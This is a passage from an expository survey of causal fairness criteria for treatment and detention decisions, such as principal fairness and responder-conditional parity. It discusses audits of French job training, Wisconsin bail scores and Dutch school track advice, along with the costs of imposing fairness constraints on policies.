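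The second rule also bears on a dispute about whether counterfactual fairness is distinct from demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that trivial changes can make any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that different causal models can fit the same data and disagree about which predictors are counterfactually fair, so equal rates cannot establish counterfactual fairness. Imai and Jiang's second rule is a counterexample to Rosenblatt's first claim, but only if the score is not itself a protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues argue that causes of a protected attribute, such as a mother's race, should normally be protected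 too.

Counterfactual fairness can favor the wrong decision when allocating help. Coston and colleagues imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Had she been a boy, she might not have needed a tutor, so a decision based on that hypothetical might deny her one. Coston and colleagues insist that she must get the tutor precisely because of the past discrimination. Holland's distinction between causes and attributes also raises the difficulty of saying what it would mean to change a person's race or sex.

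Plecko and Bareinboim combine the two families in a stricter version of benefit fairness. If clinicians consider some effect of sex on expected benefit unfair, they recalculate the benefit without it. In the surgery example, women have milder illness because regular screening finds their cancers earlier. When clinicians remove this effect, they operate on the more severely ill half of each sex, including 79 percent of the women and 65 percent of the men whom surgery would save. The adjustment equalizes overall surgery rates but reverses the gap among responders. It is also unclear why an advantage like early diagnosis should entitle women to more operations.

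### When the person treated bears the burden

In the detention example, a responder is someone whose crime detention would prevent. Detention mainly benefits potential victims, while the responder loses their freedom. If an employment office trains a larger share of responders in group A, responders in group B can complain, but if a judge detains a larger share of responders in A, it is those in A who can complain, because similar people in B go free. Potential victims of the people released in B may also object. If people mostly commit crimes against members of their own group, the gap in detention rates harms defendants in A and potential victims in B, so responder-conditional parity protects both, even though their interests are opposed.

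Kallus and Zhou limited their interpretation of gaps to treatments that confer a benefit. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) similarly distinguishes benefit programs from punitive decisions such as denying bail. The main concern is missing people in need in the first case and wrongly classifying people as high-risk in the second. The same forecast can serve either purpose. *Case Study* (2020) describes a program that uses predictions of new misdemeanor cases to prepare offers of social services, so an unfair model harms the people it fails to flag.

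For detention, this focuses on people who would commit no crime if released. In Imai and Jiang's table, the judge detains 60 of 210 such people in group A (29 percent) and 60 of 240 in group B (25 percent). The rates differ because a larger share of A's 210 are in the backlash group, whom detention itself would lead to offend. Belonging to that group is no reason to be detained more often than safe people, since both would obey the law if free. Counterfactual equalized odds detects this disparity but principal fairness does not, so conditioning on Y(0) alone has a stronger justification here than in job training.

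Among people who would offend if released, however, both potential outcomes matter, because on this measure detention prevents a crime by a preventable person but not by a dangerous one. Only 70 of the 250 detentions in group A prevent a crime, compared with 80 of the 220 in group B. Detentions that prevent no crime affect 36 percent of all members of A and 28 percent of all members of B, even though the judge detains each type at the same rate in both groups.

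Imai and Jiang note that a decision can be fair for one outcome and unfair for another. Suppose Y = 1 means the defendant keeps their job. Almost no one would then be a responder to detention, so equal detention rates among responders would protect hardly anyone. The people with the most at stake would be the anti-responders, who lose their jobs only if detained. Principal fairness requires equal detention rates among anti-responders, but responder-conditional parity does not.

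## Audits of job training, pretrial decisions and school placement

Researchers have applied these measures to data from a French job-search trial, a Wisconsin court and Dutch primary schools. The French study audits a hypothetical targeting rule. The other two audit real decisions that a judge and teachers made, and examine whether a risk score or a test result made those decisions fairer.

### Job-search programs in France

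In a large trial, Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand randomly assigned French job seekers to a public program, a program run by a private contractor, or a control group. Kallus and Zhou used the data to ask which responders would miss out if an agency offered the public program to the people with the highest expected benefit. They compared the 3,385 people assigned to the public program with the control group; together, the two groups had about 7,950 people. Assignment to the program had a small but statistically significant effect, raising the share who found work by 2.3 percentage points.

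The rule ranks people by 12 features, including education, past salary, reason for unemployment, region, experience in the previous job and number of children. Kallus and Zhou left out some features because an agency that cared about fairness would probably not use them. Nationality, gender and age are not among the 12, although experience and number of children are related to age.

The job training audit compared job seekers' treatment rates at each possible cut-off by nationality (French or foreign), gender (women or others) and age (under or over 26). Among responders, it found little or no gap by nationality or gender, but a gap of up to 10 percentage points by age, with older responders less likely to get a place.

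Because so few people respond, even a little harm can change these estimates a lot. Suppose the rule selects half of a group, and the expected benefit is 3.3 percent in that half and 1.3 percent in the other, which gives the trial's average of 2.3 percent. If the program harms nobody, the rule selects 72 percent of the group's responders. If it may harm up to 1 percent of either half, that rate could be from 59 to 77 percent. If the effects were ten times as large, the same amount of harm would give a range of only 70 to 72 percent. With the smaller effects, the rates for two age groups with identical trial results could differ by as much as 18 points, so a measured gap of 10 points would be convincing only if harm were very rare or similar in both groups.

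Kallus's later analysis of this trial showed that some harm occurred, so the estimates that assume monotonicity cannot be exactly right. The published ranges may also be slightly off where the expected benefit is negative.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With this many participants, the standard error of the average effect is about 1 percentage point for any employment rate between 20 and 80 percent, and it is larger within each age group. Kallus and Zhou averaged their results over 50 random splits of the same participants, so the splits cannot measure how much the gap would change in a new trial. The shaded bands in their charts represent different limits on harm and do not include sampling error.

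Among people who are not responders, treatment rates may differ by all three characteristics. Men, for instance, were more likely than women to get a place that would not help them. These gaps are easier to estimate, but they add little to a comparison of overall treatment rates, because if about 98 percent of a group are not responders, their treatment rate is almost the same as the whole group's.

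The ranking curves that compare people across groups gave the clearest result. Within each age group, the ranking separated responders from non-responders about equally well. Yet it placed younger non-responders above older responders clearly more often than it placed older non-responders above younger responders. Suppose a program harms nobody, and its expected benefit is 4 percent for half of the younger people and 2 percent for the rest, and 3 percent and 1.5 percent for the two halves of the older people. The upper half of each age group then contains two-thirds of that group's responders. But a younger non-responder outranks an older responder 66 percent of the time, while an older non-responder outranks a younger responder 17 percent of the time. An agency that filled its places from the top of this list would pass over many older people whom the program would help and admit younger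 people whom it would not.

Kallus and Zhou simplified the trial by treating everyone as having the same odds of assignment to the program, although the odds differed by region. They also counted people as treated if they were assigned, whether or not they took part. A responder in this audit is therefore someone who finds work only if assigned. Someone who would have benefited from the program but would not have attended counts as a non-responder. Kallus and Zhou defend this choice by arguing that assignment is what a policymaker controls.

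### A risk score for judges in Wisconsin

Some American courts give judges a Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores that predict whether an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or a new violent crime before trial. The formula uses age and criminal history, but not gender or race. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they believe is the first real-world randomized trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. Court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge a printout of the scores and a bail recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

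The preliminary data cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year of the trial, with 12 months of follow-up. The judge released about three-quarters of them on a signature bond, which requires a promise to return but no payment. The others had to deposit cash, either less than $1,000 or a larger amount. The published counts give the following shares.

| Share required to deposit cash | Judge without the scores | Judge with the scores |
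|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% (41 of 196) | 16.2% (33 of 204) |
| Men | 26.4% (197 of 747) | 28.2% (210 of 744) |
| Non-white men | 28.7% (105 of 366) | 29.9% (110 of 368) |
| White men | 24.1% (92 of 381) | 26.6% (100 of 376) |

The gap between men and women was 5.5 points without the scores and 12.0 points with them. Chance could explain this increase, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 15 points. The gap between non-white and white men hardly changed, falling from 4.5 to 3.3 points.

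Imai and colleagues sorted people into four types by the mildest decision that would prevent a bad outcome, so that they could compare people who respond to bail in the same way. A signature bond is enough for safe people, a small cash bond for easily preventable cases, and a large cash bond for preventable cases. Risky people have the bad outcome whatever the judge decides. If cash bonds are the treatment, the responders are the easily preventable and preventable cases. For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimate that 67 percent of people are safe, 6 percent easily preventable, 7 percent preventable and 20 percent risky.

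Their measure of unfairness is the largest difference between groups within a type. Let z = 1 if the judge sees the scores and z = 0 if not, and let D(z) be the resulting decision, from 0 for a signature bond to 2 for a large cash bond. For people of type r,

Δ_r(z) = max over a, a′ and d of |P(D(z) ≥ d | A = a, R = r) − P(D(z) ≥ d | A = a′, R = r)|,

where R is the person's type, a and a′ are two groups and d is a level of bail. In Dane County the maximum always occurred at d = 1, so Δ_r(z) is the gap in the chance of having to deposit any cash. If Δ_r(1) is greater than Δ_r(0), the scores made decisions less equal among people of that type.

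Even without the scores, the judge seemed more likely to require cash from men than from women of the same type. The scores appeared to widen this gap. The increase was largest, and statistically significant, when the outcome was violent crime and the person was not safe. Among men, the scores had no significant effect on the racial gap for any type or outcome. Imai and colleagues did not compare women by race because the trial included too few women.

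The result for violent crime depends on very few women. More than 90 percent of arrestees are safe with respect to violent crime. If the same is true of the 400 women in the data, fewer than 40 belong to the other three types, and those are split between cases with and without the scores. The estimate therefore relies heavily on a statistical model that predicts each person's type from their records.

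Δ_r(z) would stay the same if a gap reversed direction, because it does not show which group is worse off. It can also rise without anyone becoming worse off. Suppose the judge, after seeing the scores, stopped requiring cash from some safe women but treated safe men as before. The gap among safe people would widen, although some women would be spared a pointless burden. This possibility is relevant because the scores seemed to make the judge more lenient toward women of every type. Imai and colleagues also estimate that a signature bond is the best decision in most cases, unless a bad outcome is much worse than needless severity. Extending the same leniency to safe men might then be a better remedy than withdrawing the scores.

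Randomizing the scores is not enough to measure these gaps. For a yes-or-no decision, one can apply the formula for past decisions to the cases with and without the scores, and subtract. The effect of the scores on the responder treatment rate is then

(success rate with the scores − success rate without them) / (m1 − m0),

where m1 and m0 are the success rates if the judge required cash from everyone or from no one. The trial gives the numerator. It does not give m1 and m0, because the judge did not set bail at random, and an auditor needs both of them for each group to calculate how large a gap is.

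Imai and colleagues therefore assume unconfoundedness, meaning that no hidden factor affects both the bail decision and the person's risk once the recorded features are taken into account. But the judge also read a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the community. To see how much this might matter, they allowed for hidden factors that affect both the decision and risk, with correlations of up to 0.3. The estimated effects of the scores on decisions changed little, but those for women became very uncertain, especially for violent crime.

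The analysis also assumes that the scores affect people's behavior only through bail, although the judge could also impose conditions such as monitoring. It further assumes that a higher bond never makes a bad outcome more likely, although someone struggling to raise the money might turn to crime. If both assumptions hold, the numerator of the formula alone shows whether the scores made the judge stricter with responders. For violent crime, the model's estimate suggests that they did, but it is inconclusive. Greater strictness should have reduced violent crime, but 5.2 percent of people committed a new violent crime without the scores and 6.3 percent with them. The increase may well be due to chance, but the randomized comparison still doesn't support the model's estimate.

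The trial may also understate the scores' effect, because the same judge decided cases with and without them, and seeing them in some cases could have changed the judge's habits in the others. Imai and colleagues looked for such a spillover between hearing dates and did not find one (p = 0.71), but their simulations suggest that the test could reliably detect only large effects, such as ones that multiply the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges whose decisions change with their exposure to a risk score. Distributing the same treated cases differently among two or three simulated judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows that the design of a trial can affect the comparison between groups.

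### Test scores and track advice in the Netherlands

Dutch children enter secondary school on one of nine track levels, from basic vocational to pre-university, and they can rarely start above the level their primary teacher recommends. The teacher makes a provisional recommendation in March, and the child takes a national test later in the spring. If the score points to a higher level, the teacher must consider an upgrade but need not grant one. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, by Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, uses this rule as a natural experiment. It covers about 27,700 students who started secondary school in 2015 or 2016, and compares those who scored exactly at the cut-off for reconsideration with those who scored one point lower.

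The study assumes that, among students with the same provisional level and similarly strict schools, chance determines who gets the extra point. Students on both sides of the cut-off had similar background characteristics, such as gender, immigrant origin, household income and mother's education, which supports this assumption. At every level in both years, teachers upgraded at most 2.4 percent of students just below the cut-off and between 3.5 and 19.5 percent of students at the cut-off.

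The treatment is an upgrade by the teacher, and the good outcome is completing a higher track than the provisional one. Responders, whom Ichino and colleagues call Helpable, complete the higher track only if upgraded. Always High students complete it with or without an upgrade, and Always Low students do not complete it either way. Monotonicity rules out students who would complete the higher track only without an upgrade.

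For every 100 students at the cut-off, the chance to reconsider led to about 4.4 extra upgrades for Helpable students, 1.5 for Always High students and 5.1 for Always Low students. Nearly half of the extra upgrades went to students who did not complete the higher track and had to change course. Because each figure is a difference between the two sides of the cut-off, the estimates do not require unconfoundedness, but they do assume that the extra point affects a student's later schooling only through the teacher's advice.

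To find the share of Helpable students who benefited, Ichino and colleagues had to divide the 4.4 percent by the proportion of students who are Helpable, as in the formula for the judge. That proportion must be at least 4.4 percent and at most 68 percent, because about 26 percent of students completed the higher track without an upgrade and about 6 percent failed to complete it after getting one. The chance to reconsider therefore raised the upgrade rate among Helpable students by between 6.5 and 100 percentage points. For Always Low students, the range is 7 to 90 points. For Always High students, whose numbers are known almost exactly, the increase is about 6 points.

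The minimum benefit for Helpable students is less certain than it looks, because just reaching the cut-off may affect a student even if the teacher does not grant an upgrade. The student may gain confidence, or have parents who press for a move to a higher track later. When Ichino and colleagues allowed for such a direct effect, using a different set of assumptions, the minimum fell from 6.5 to 3.0 points. They describe their conclusions as robust, but this applies to the sign of the effect and not to its minimum size.

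They also weighed the benefits of upgrades against the harm to students who later have to change track. Across all students, they could not reject the view that teachers do at least as well with the scores as without them, even if a failed upgrade is as bad as a missed one. They conclude that only unrealistic weights would justify a ban on upgrades. But at two levels, which together contain half of the students who could move up, the data favor a ban under weights that do not seem unrealistic. A failed upgrade only has to be more than about 0.3 or 0.5 times as bad as a missed one.

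Ichino and colleagues measured fairness as the difference in upgrade rates between groups within each type. Unlike the measure in the bail study, this difference keeps its sign, so it shows which group was upgraded more often. At the cut-off, teachers upgraded immigrants more often than other students within each of the three types. On the vocational tracks, they also upgraded students from households with below-median income more often than richer students, though this gap was smaller. There was no significant income gap on the academic tracks and no significant gender gap on any track.

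Just below the cut-off, the gaps for immigrants were close to zero. On vocational tracks, richer students were slightly more likely to get one of the rare exceptional upgrades, perhaps because their parents pressed for it.

Ichino and colleagues conclude that access to test scores makes advice fairer to immigrants and poorer students. But principal fairness requires equal rates, and teachers upgrade these students more often at the cut-off, so the conclusion depends on their provisional advice having been too low. Earlier research on teacher bias makes this plausible, but the comparison at the cut-off can't establish it. Teachers upgrade almost nobody just below the cut-off, so gaps between groups there are bound to be small. An audit of the whole process would have to compare the final recommendations of Helpable students from each group, including those whose provisional advice was already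 right. For immigrants who are Always Low, the more frequent upgrades are in any case a disadvantage, because they lead to a change of track.

### What the three designs can show

The studies differ in what chance decided, and therefore in what the auditor had to assume.

| | French job seekers | Wisconsin arrestees | Dutch students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision audited | Hypothetical ranking by expected benefit | A judge's bail decisions | Teachers' upgrades |
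| What chance decided | Who was assigned to the program | Whether the judge saw the scores | Whether the student reached the cut-off |
| Hidden information behind the decision | None, by design | Assumed irrelevant to the outcome | Assumed irrelevant to the outcome |
| Harm from the treatment | Allowed up to a limit | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The French study assigned the treatment itself at random, so the trial shows how each group responds to it. The weakness is that real caseworkers might not follow the rule being audited. The trial's lottery gave younger and older responders the same chance of a place, apart from regional differences in the odds. The age gap would appear only if an agency replaced the lottery with targeting.

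In the other two studies, the information given to the judge or teacher was randomized, which is the right way to test whether the information changes decisions. But to estimate gaps within each type, both studies assume unconfoundedness, so the estimated rates can differ between types only because the types have different records. This helps explain why the leniency toward women appeared for all four types of arrestee, and the advantage for immigrants for all three types of student. Imai and colleagues take the pattern among women as a sign that the scores did not help the judge tell safe women from risky ones, but their assumption makes such a pattern likely even if the judge could tell them apart at the hearing.

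To avoid this problem, an employment office could ask caseworkers to record whom they would choose, then allocate the places by lottery. The caseworker's choice would be a trait fixed before the trial, so the ratio that Comey, Eng and Pei use for such traits would give the responder treatment rate of the caseworkers' choices in each group. That estimate would still require monotonicity, but it would reflect any skill or prejudice the caseworkers brought to the interview. A court could not easily do the same, because it would have to decide by lottery who must pay for their release.

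## Imposing equal treatment of responders on a policy, and its costs

An agency that finds a gap between its groups' responder treatment rates could require its policy to close the gap. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) mentions a failed Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. A similar rule for treatments would change who gets a place and, usually, how many people the program helps.

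### Turning the measure into a constraint

In Example 2, groups A and B each have two halves of 500 people. The expected benefits are 60 and 20 percent in A's halves, and 50 and 30 percent in B's. With 1,000 places, the office trains the half with the higher expected benefit in each group, reaching 75 percent of A's responders but only 62.5 percent of B's.

Under monotonicity, the weighted form that Imai and Jiang give the responder treatment rate is

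t_a = E[wD | A = a], with w(x) = τ(x) / E[τ | A = a].

The weights average 1 within each group. In group A, they are 1.5 in the upper half and 0.5 in the lower half, and in group B, they are 1.25 and 0.75. Responder-conditional parity is therefore the same as unconditional parity in a population where people count in proportion to their expected benefit. Imai and Jiang suggest estimating the weights and then using them in existing software that learns policies under ordinary parity constraints.

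This works because the weights do not depend on the policy. Whether someone is a responder depends on their two potential outcomes, so changing the policy does not change who the responders are. Each decision to train someone adds a fixed amount to their group's rate, which makes the constraint linear. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that a single linear program finds the best policy that satisfies principal fairness when the features take finitely many values. The same argument applies to responders alone. In Example 2, the program would have four unknowns, the chance of a place in each half of each group.

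Other criteria lack this property. Calibration compares outcomes among the people treated, who change whenever the policy does. An employment office would have the same problem equalizing training rates among people who found jobs, because training affects who finds one.

Even for responders, the property depends on the assumption that treating one person doesn't change whether another would benefit. If graduates of the course compete for the same vacancies, training another 500 people could turn some responders into non-responders. Weights estimated from a small trial would then be wrong for a large program.

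### Putting a price on the gap

The office can also solve the problem by attaching a price to the gap, called a Lagrange multiplier. Let N_a be the number of responders in group a. Training one more member of group A with features x adds τ(x) to the expected number of people helped, and τ(x)/N_A to the group's responder treatment rate. If the office charges itself λ for each unit by which t_A exceeds t_B, the value of training a person becomes

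- τ(x)(1 − λ/N_A) in group A
- τ(x)(1 + λ/N_B) in group B.

The office fills its places with the people with the highest adjusted values, and raises λ until the two rates are equal. The adjustment multiplies all expected benefits in a group by the same factor, so it never changes the order within a group, and each group ends up with its own cut-off.

In Example 2, the right penalty is 1.33 jobs for each percentage point of the gap. It multiplies benefits in group A by two-thirds and benefits in group B by four-thirds. B's upper half then ranks first, with an adjusted benefit of 67 percent. A's upper half and B's lower half tie at 40 percent, and A's lower half ranks last at 13 percent. After training B's upper half, the office has 500 places left for the two tied halves. To equalize the rates at two-thirds, it gives 444 places to A's upper half and 56 to B's lower half, choosing people within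 each half by lottery.

Unconditional parity instead requires adding the same bonus for everyone in one group and subtracting a fixed amount for everyone in the other, whatever their expected benefit. A large enough bonus can give a place to someone the course cannot help, whereas multiplying an expected benefit of zero leaves it at zero.

*Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Zhou, 2024) derives both adjustments for a more general problem, in which an agency can only recommend a treatment and other people decide whether to follow the recommendation. The responder constraint then applies to the treatment people actually receive. The constraint relies on the assumption that the recommendation affects outcomes only through the treatment, so a recommendation cannot turn anyone into a responder.

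Zhou finds a policy by adapting an algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues developed for classifiers. Each round finds the best policy under the current penalties for violating the constraints, then adjusts the penalties according to how far that policy violates each constraint. The final answer is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. Mixing may be necessary, as in Example 2, where no penalty alone determines how to divide the places between the halves that tie.

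A policy that equalizes estimated rates in one sample may not equalize the true rates. Zhou therefore splits the data in two. The first part yields a provisional policy and an estimate of how noisy its constraints are. The method bases the leeway it allows on that noise, then searches the second part for policies that perform about as well as the provisional one. This gives tighter control over the gap among new people, but it cannot make up for uninformative data. With effects as small as those in the French job-training trial, an optimizer could easily use places to correct a gap that was mostly noise.

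The constraint also doesn't guarantee equal rates if monotonicity fails. If the office adopts the new policy in Example 2 but the course harms up to 5 percent of each half, the true rates could differ by as much as 5.9 points in B's favor or 4.6 points in A's favor.

### How many fewer people the program helps

The original policy in Example 2 finds work for 550 people who would otherwise be unemployed, 300 in group A and 250 in group B. Under responder-conditional parity, the total falls to 533, with about 267 in each group. To reach parity, the office moves 56 places from people in A with a 60 percent chance of benefiting to people in B with a 30 percent chance, so 33 responders in A lose a place and 17 in B gain one.

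The cost depends on the budget, because the budget determines whose places the office has to move.

| Places | Most people the office can help | Gap in responder treatment rates | Most it can help with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 75 points in A's favor | 273 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 12.5 points in A's favor | 533 |
| 1,500 | 700 | 25 points in B's favor | 680 |

With 500 places, the efficient policy trains only A's upper half and reaches none of B's responders. Closing this gap reduces the number of jobs by only 9 percent, because B's upper half benefits almost as much as A's. With 1,000 places, the gap is much smaller, and closing it reduces the number of jobs by 3 percent. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs are lost by closing it. That loss depends on the difference in expected benefit between the people who lose places and the people who gain them.

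All these totals assume that the office may set different cut-offs for the two groups, which treats people with the same expected benefit differently because of their group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the law sometimes prohibits even risk estimates that depend on race or gender. Suppose the office may use only the feature that separates the upper halves from the lower ones. If it trains a share u of both upper halves and a share l of both lower halves, the responder treatment rates are

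t_A = 0.75u + 0.25l and t_B = 0.625u + 0.375l.

These are equal only if u = l, so the office has to allocate its places by lottery. With 1,000 places, it would then help 400 people instead of 550. Both groups would be worse off, including B, whose treatment rate the rule was supposed to raise. B's rate would fall from 62.5 to 50 percent.

### The Pareto-domination theorem

The lottery is an extreme case of a general problem with fairness constraints. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the same budget that every stakeholder prefers. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, in almost every policy-making problem, policies that satisfy principal fairness or counterfactual equalized odds are strongly Pareto dominated.

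The theorem assumes that each stakeholder assigns a value to treating each person and judges a policy by the sum of these values over the people it treats. Stakeholders must agree on whether treating each person is worthwhile and on who should get priority within each group, but they may disagree about how much weight one group should have relative to another. In college admissions, for instance, everyone might want more graduates, while some also put a high value on admitting students from an underrepresented group.

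With such preferences, every efficient policy uses a cut-off for each group. If a policy treats someone and passes over a higher-ranked member of the same group, all stakeholders would prefer to swap the two. Principal fairness generally rules out cut-off policies because it imposes too many conditions. With two groups, the budget and equal treatment rates among responders together determine both cut-offs, so the rates among the other types will match across the groups only by coincidence.

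"Almost every" is a technical term here. It allows exceptions, but they are as rare as an infinitely sharp dart hitting the exact center of a target, and a slight change in the population removes them. The theorem also requires the value of treatment to vary smoothly across people, without large groups who share exactly the same value.

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulation of a college that can admit half of its 100,000 applicants. For each causal fairness criterion they tested, the best policy that satisfied it produced both fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some unconstrained policy. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because in this simulation it required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

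Example 2 has clumps, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but the conclusion still holds. Since 20 percent of each half of each group would find work without the course, principal fairness requires equal overall treatment rates as well as equal rates among responders. The best policy that meets these conditions trains all of B's upper half, three-quarters of A's upper half and one-quarter of A's lower half, and helps 250 people in each group. Equalizing only the responder treatment rates helps about 267 in each group with the same 1,000 places, so anyone who cares about either group should prefer it.

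### Whether the theorem covers responders alone

The theorem does not cover responder-conditional parity when that is the only fairness requirement. For any number of groups, the budget and the equal rates together impose as many conditions as there are cut-offs. Suitable cut-offs always exist, because the office can lower them all together, keeping responder treatment rates equal and settling ties by lottery, until it runs out of places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues state that the theorem does not extend to demographic parity or to equal false positive rates, which likewise impose only one equality between two groups.

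A policy that satisfies responder-conditional parity can still be dominated, depending on whose preferences count. Suppose group B is disadvantaged, and every stakeholder values a job for a member of B at least as much as a job for a member of A. With 1,500 places, equalizing the rates lowers the number of people helped in B from 400 to 340 and the total from 700 to 680, so all of these stakeholders would reject it. With 1,000 places, equalizing the rates raises the number helped in B, so a stakeholder who gives B enough extra weight would accept the lower total.

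The theorem also excludes some reasonable preferences. One committee member may want to train the people most likely to benefit, while another wants to start with those who have been unemployed longest. They disagree about the order within a group, so the theorem does not apply to them. It also does not cover anyone who objects to inequality between groups whichever group is ahead. A stakeholder who adds up values person by person can favor one particular group, but cannot favor whichever group is behind. People who value equal rates in themselves may not consider a policy with more jobs and a wider gap an improvement.

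### Infra-marginality

A second objection is that treatment rates can differ between groups even when the policy applies the same standard to everyone. An efficient policy depends on people at the margin, whose expected benefit is close to the cut-off. A treatment rate also reflects people far above and below the cut-off, which is why economists call the problem infra-marginality.

Suppose the expected benefits in group A were 70 and 10 percent instead of 60 and 20. The office would still train both upper halves, so its decisions would not change. But A's responder treatment rate would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent, and the gap with B would double. An auditor who saw the wider gap might think the office had become less fair, when only the distribution of expected benefit in group A had changed.

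Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example based on a survey of about 15,000 American adults. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5 percent risk of diabetes, they screen 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To screen 75 percent of each group, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 percent for white Americans. They would then miss some Asian Americans whose risk justifies screening, and screen some white Americans whose risk is too low to justify it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that such disparities reflect the distribution of risk more than the quality of the decisions.

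The medical screening example is stronger than a similar argument about job training would be. Doctors can screen everyone who would benefit, so testing one patient does not deprive another of a test, and moving the cut-offs harms people in both groups. A training office with a fixed number of places has to turn away some people who would benefit. When it moves places from group A to group B, people in A lose but people in B gain, and the drop in total benefit is not enough to decide whether the exchange is fair.

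The distribution of expected benefit also depends partly on the agency. The average benefit in a group depends on its members and the course, but how widely the estimates spread around that average depends on the features the agency collects. In Example 2, the whole gap comes from a feature that is less informative about group B. If a better question divided B into halves with expected benefits of 60 and 20 percent, training the upper half of each group would help 600 people and reach 75 percent of the responders in each group. The office would close the gap and help 50 more people than before, instead of 17 fewer.

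This is a good reason to use the criterion for audits even if an agency never imposes it. Kallus and Zhou defined their measures to assess policies that already rank people by expected benefit. An audit can prompt an agency to look for better features, or for a better course for the group that is missing out. Zhou reaches a similar conclusion in a study of text reminders about renewing food benefits in San Francisco. The reminders had less effect on whether nonwhite recipients attended the required interview, and Zhou suggests that investing in encouragement may work better overall than constraining who gets reminders.

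### Choosing by consequences

Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and let the agency choose the policy with the best expected consequences, counting any extra value it places on helping a particular group. They cite *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), in which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues developed this approach. The employment office would have to decide how many jobs in group A it would give up for one more job in group B.

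Responder-conditional parity implies an answer to that question, but the answer changes with the budget. With 500 places, the office gives places to people in B with a 50 percent chance of benefiting instead of people in A with a 60 percent chance, so it treats one job in B as worth 1.2 jobs in A. With 1,000 places, it treats one job in B as worth two in A, and with 1,500, as worth only two-thirds of one. The two groups' needs and histories are the same in all three cases. An agency that wants to help B because of past discrimination would find it hard to justify weights that vary with the budget.

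Stating the weights openly has drawbacks too. In Example 2, an office with 1,000 places that counted a job in group B as worth 1.5 jobs in group A would keep the original policy and its 12.5-point gap. If it raised the weight slightly above two, it would give every place to group B. The change would be more gradual with more detailed features, but a small disagreement about the weight could still affect many people. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge considerable practical difficulties in finding out what people prefer and estimating the effects of each decision.

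Viviano and Bradic, in *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), propose a compromise. The agency identifies the Pareto frontier, which contains the policies that cannot be changed to make one group better off without making another worse off, and picks the fairest of them by its chosen measure of fairness. If the office in Example 2 can set separate cut-offs and measures fairness by the gap between responder treatment rates, it picks the policy that helps 267 people in each group. If the office may not use group membership, the lottery is off the frontier, because training both upper halves is better for A and for B. The office then keeps the original policy and accepts the gap. The method therefore never equalizes two groups by making both worse off, although it still allows large losses to one group for the sake of another.

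### What current policy-learning methods impose

Recent methods for learning fair policies, including Bearth and colleagues' (2025) and Chen, Qian and Chen's *FairITR* (2026), mostly equalize overall treatment rates. This constraint is easier to impose than equal treatment of responders because it does not require monotonicity and uses only the decisions and group membership, so errors in the estimated benefits cannot distort it.

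Zhou sets out the responder constraint in full but equalizes overall treatment rates instead when optimizing a policy for real data. The data come from Cook County, Illinois, where judges receive recommendations about which defendants to release under electronic monitoring. Zhou set the cost of a missed court date at 100 and of monitoring one person at 20, then looked for the recommendations with the lowest total cost. Equalizing monitoring rates by race substantially reduced monitoring of nonwhite defendants, while monitoring of white defendants and the total cost rose only a little. Equalizing rates between women and men offered much less room for improvement. Zhou calls the costs arbitrary and warns that the records probably leave out factors that influenced both the judges' decisions and the defendants' behavior.

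Even if equalizing monitoring rates barely worsens outcomes, equalizing rates among responders could worsen them more, because the two constraints can require quite different policies. In Cook County, responders would be the defendants who appear in court only if monitored. Given the data in Example 2 and 1,000 places, a method that equalizes overall rates would return the office's original policy, which already trains half of each group. The constraint would not worsen outcomes, but B's responders would still be 12.5 percentage points less likely than A's to get a place.

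## Whether benefiting from a treatment gives a person a claim to it

In Example 2, responders in group B are less likely to get a place than responders in group A. Those in group B can complain of unfairness only if the fact that they would benefit from the course gives them some claim to it. An argument for responder-conditional parity based on such a claim has four premises.

1. People whom a treatment would benefit have a claim to it, and people whom it would not benefit have none.
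2. Responders' claims are equally strong, whichever group they belong to.
3. If there is too little of a treatment for everyone with an equal claim, each of them should have an equal chance of getting it.
4. Responders have equal chances only if the responder treatment rate is the same in every group.

It follows that when places are scarce, an allocation is fair only if it satisfies responder-conditional parity. The premises draw on two philosophical theories, neither of which supports the whole argument.

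### Claims across outcomes

Kallus and Zhou suggest grounding the claim to treatment in the work of the legal scholar Matthew Adler. In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism* (2016), Adler defines a claim as a relation between one person and two outcomes. A person has a claim in favor of whichever outcome leaves them better off, and a null claim if they are equally well off in both. If only employment matters, a responder has a claim to a place on the course, a non-responder has a null claim, and an anti-responder has a claim to be left out.

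The strength of conflicting claims may depend on how much each person would gain, how well off they are, and how deserving they are. Adler argues that if two people would gain the same amount and are equally deserving, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. With some further axioms, this leads to ranking outcomes by the sum of g(w) over all people, where w is a person's well-being and g rises ever more slowly as w increases. If g is the square root, for example, raising someone from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the sum, while raising someone from 16 to 21 adds only about 0.58.

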